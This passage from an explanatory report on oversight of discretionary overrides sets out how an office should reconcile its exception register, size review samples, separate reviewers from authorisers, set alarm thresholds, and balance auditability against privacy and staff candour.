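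The unexplained override is the most serious finding. The payment went out under a duty manager's account while he was on leave. The investigator should add the override to the register with "none found" as the authoriser, because otherwise the register would contain only the exceptions that someone was willing to admit.

For the abstention confirmed by email, the log contained only a second referee's later signature and counted the case as normal. It now moves to the exceptions. The corrected totals are:

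> Exceptions: 360 − 4 + 1 = 357
>
> Normal decisions: 9,640 + 4 − 1 = 9,643
>
> Register entries with a real exception: 344 + 3 + 1 + 7 + 2 = 357

The two sides now match and add up to 10,000, but one of the decisions counted as normal may still be an abstention. Zhao would call its status *undecidable*, since the log that could have settled it is missing. The office should report the gap in the log as a separate failure and should not accuse the referee of inventing the entry.

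The rates for each path are also worth reporting. Before the corrections, 4.4% of all exceptions had no entry, compared with 10% of overrides. With only 20 overrides, the difference may be due to chance, but a missing entry is much more harmful when money has left without a signature.

### Which exceptions to review

Someone independent should review all 20 overrides, because each one bypassed a safeguard and reviewing them all takes only about ten hours. For the other 337 exceptions, a random sample can work. Suppose 10 of them have a serious fault, such as a made-up reason. If the reviewer draws 68, the chance that at least one of the faulty ones is in the sample is

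> 1 − C(327, 68) / C(337, 68) ≈ 90%

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all 68 come from the 327 sound exceptions.

| Sample size | 1 faulty exception | 3 faulty exceptions | 10 faulty exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 10% | 27% | 66% |
| 68 | 20% | 49% | 90% |
| 135 | 40% | 79% | Over 99% |

A sample can reveal widespread problems but often misses a single bad case. At half an hour each, reviewing the 20 overrides and a sample of 68 takes 44 hours, compared with about 179 hours for reviewing everything. Where one faulty exception could kill somebody, the office should review all exceptions of that type.

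These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every fault she reads. If she recognises only half, her chance of detecting at least one of the ten faults drops from 90% to about 65%. Giving her access to the bank records and the original documents may therefore help more than enlarging the sample.

Jarmak recommends also sampling unflagged cases to estimate how many problems the monitoring missed. If 96 of the normal decisions contain an error the referee should have caught, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The sample should include cases where monitoring is likely to fail. If the office samples those cases more heavily, it has to correct for the uneven sampling, as with an AI judge's abstentions.

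The reviewer shouldn't be the authoriser, the person who requested the exception, or anyone who works for either of them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* points to two security controls from the US standards agency NIST, one on dividing duties between people and the other on protecting audit information from changes and deletion. A simple rule against reviewing your own work isn't enough, because two duty managers could review each other's overrides, and each would have a reason to be lenient. A small office could exchange reviewers with another agency. The reviewers, not the managers, should draw the sample after the quarter ends, so that nobody knows in advance which entries they will read.

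The register should send the reviewer an alarm, without waiting for a quarterly review, when an exception expires without a closing entry or when the log contains an action under an expired waiver. Further cases should then go back through the normal gate until somebody renews the waiver. A reminder to the person responsible before the expiry date will prevent some of these alarms.

Alarms for repeated exceptions need a threshold. Suppose a rule averages two overrides a month. If the overrides occur independently, chance alone will produce six or more in about 1.7% of months. An alarm set at six would then give a false alarm about once every five years. An office with 50 such rules would get nearly one a month, which is manageable.

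A monthly count can miss repeated exceptions to rules that rarely apply, though. Mulloy waived the shuttle constraint on six flights out of six, but at one waiver per flight, the count might never have reached six in a month. The alarm should therefore also depend on the share of applicable cases in which people set a rule aside.

### What the record costs

Filling in nine fields can take longer than an emergency allows. Software can add the case identifier, time and account automatically, while the authoriser chooses a rule and a reason from two lists and confirms the scope. The remaining fields can follow within an hour, along with a fixed copy of the files that were open at the time. This reduces the delay to a few seconds, but an explanation written an hour later may be influenced by the outcome, and the authoriser may not have read every open file. If a delay of even a few seconds could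 lead to a death, the authoriser should act first and complete the whole entry afterwards.

The register also collects private information, such as Dana's illness and the threat of eviction. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording as little personal content as possible and logging who reads the log. The entry can refer to the eviction notice without containing a copy. *aiAuthZ* also encrypts the sensitive content and stores it separately from the hashes in the chain. When the retention period ends, the system erases this content but keeps the row and records the erasure. An auditor can still check the chain and see that someone made a decision.

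However, she can no longer check whether the evidence supported it. This trade-off is unavoidable wherever the law requires deletion, as it does after a court refuses a live face search. A hash can also reveal short content. If the erased field could only have contained "illness" or "eviction", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the content before hashing prevents this, as long as the office erases that number too.

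Staff may also worry about their own privacy. Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs shouldn't become an excuse to surveil workers. If managers use the register to rank referees by how often they abstain, referees will sign more drafts they have doubts about. The office could show individual figures only to reviewers investigating a specific problem, but a referee may still worry that her manager will see them.

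Fear of lawsuits can keep candid objections out of the register, as it can with a company's police-referral files. The office can ask people to record what they saw and which rule they applied, and leave legal conclusions to lawyers. "I called one referee and did not try the next county" is more useful than "I was negligent", and less legally risky to write. Some risk remains, because the facts alone may be damaging.

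To encourage honesty, a legislature could keep the reviewer's later analysis out of lawsuits, as some countries do for safety reports in medicine and aviation. The opening entry should stay available to the courts. Otherwise, a claimant harmed by an override could lose the best evidence of what the manager knew, and the protection would mostly benefit the office.

Finally, people who fill in the same form every day learn what to write to get past it. Jarmak warns that forced prompts may teach experienced reviewers to enter meaningless text. In a 199-person experiment she describes, making people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced their overreliance on it, but they most disliked the versions that worked best. So if nobody complains about a form, it may not be making them think.

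Her remedy is to ask for a claim that someone can check. The duty manager can answer "Have you reviewed this case?" by ticking a box, but has to find the eviction notice to answer "What harm will occur, by what date, and which document shows it?" Reviewers can also look for repeated wording, and the office can drop any field that nobody has used in a year. A manager can still invent a plausible answer, or have a chatbot write one, so the reviewer has to open the document in at least some cases.
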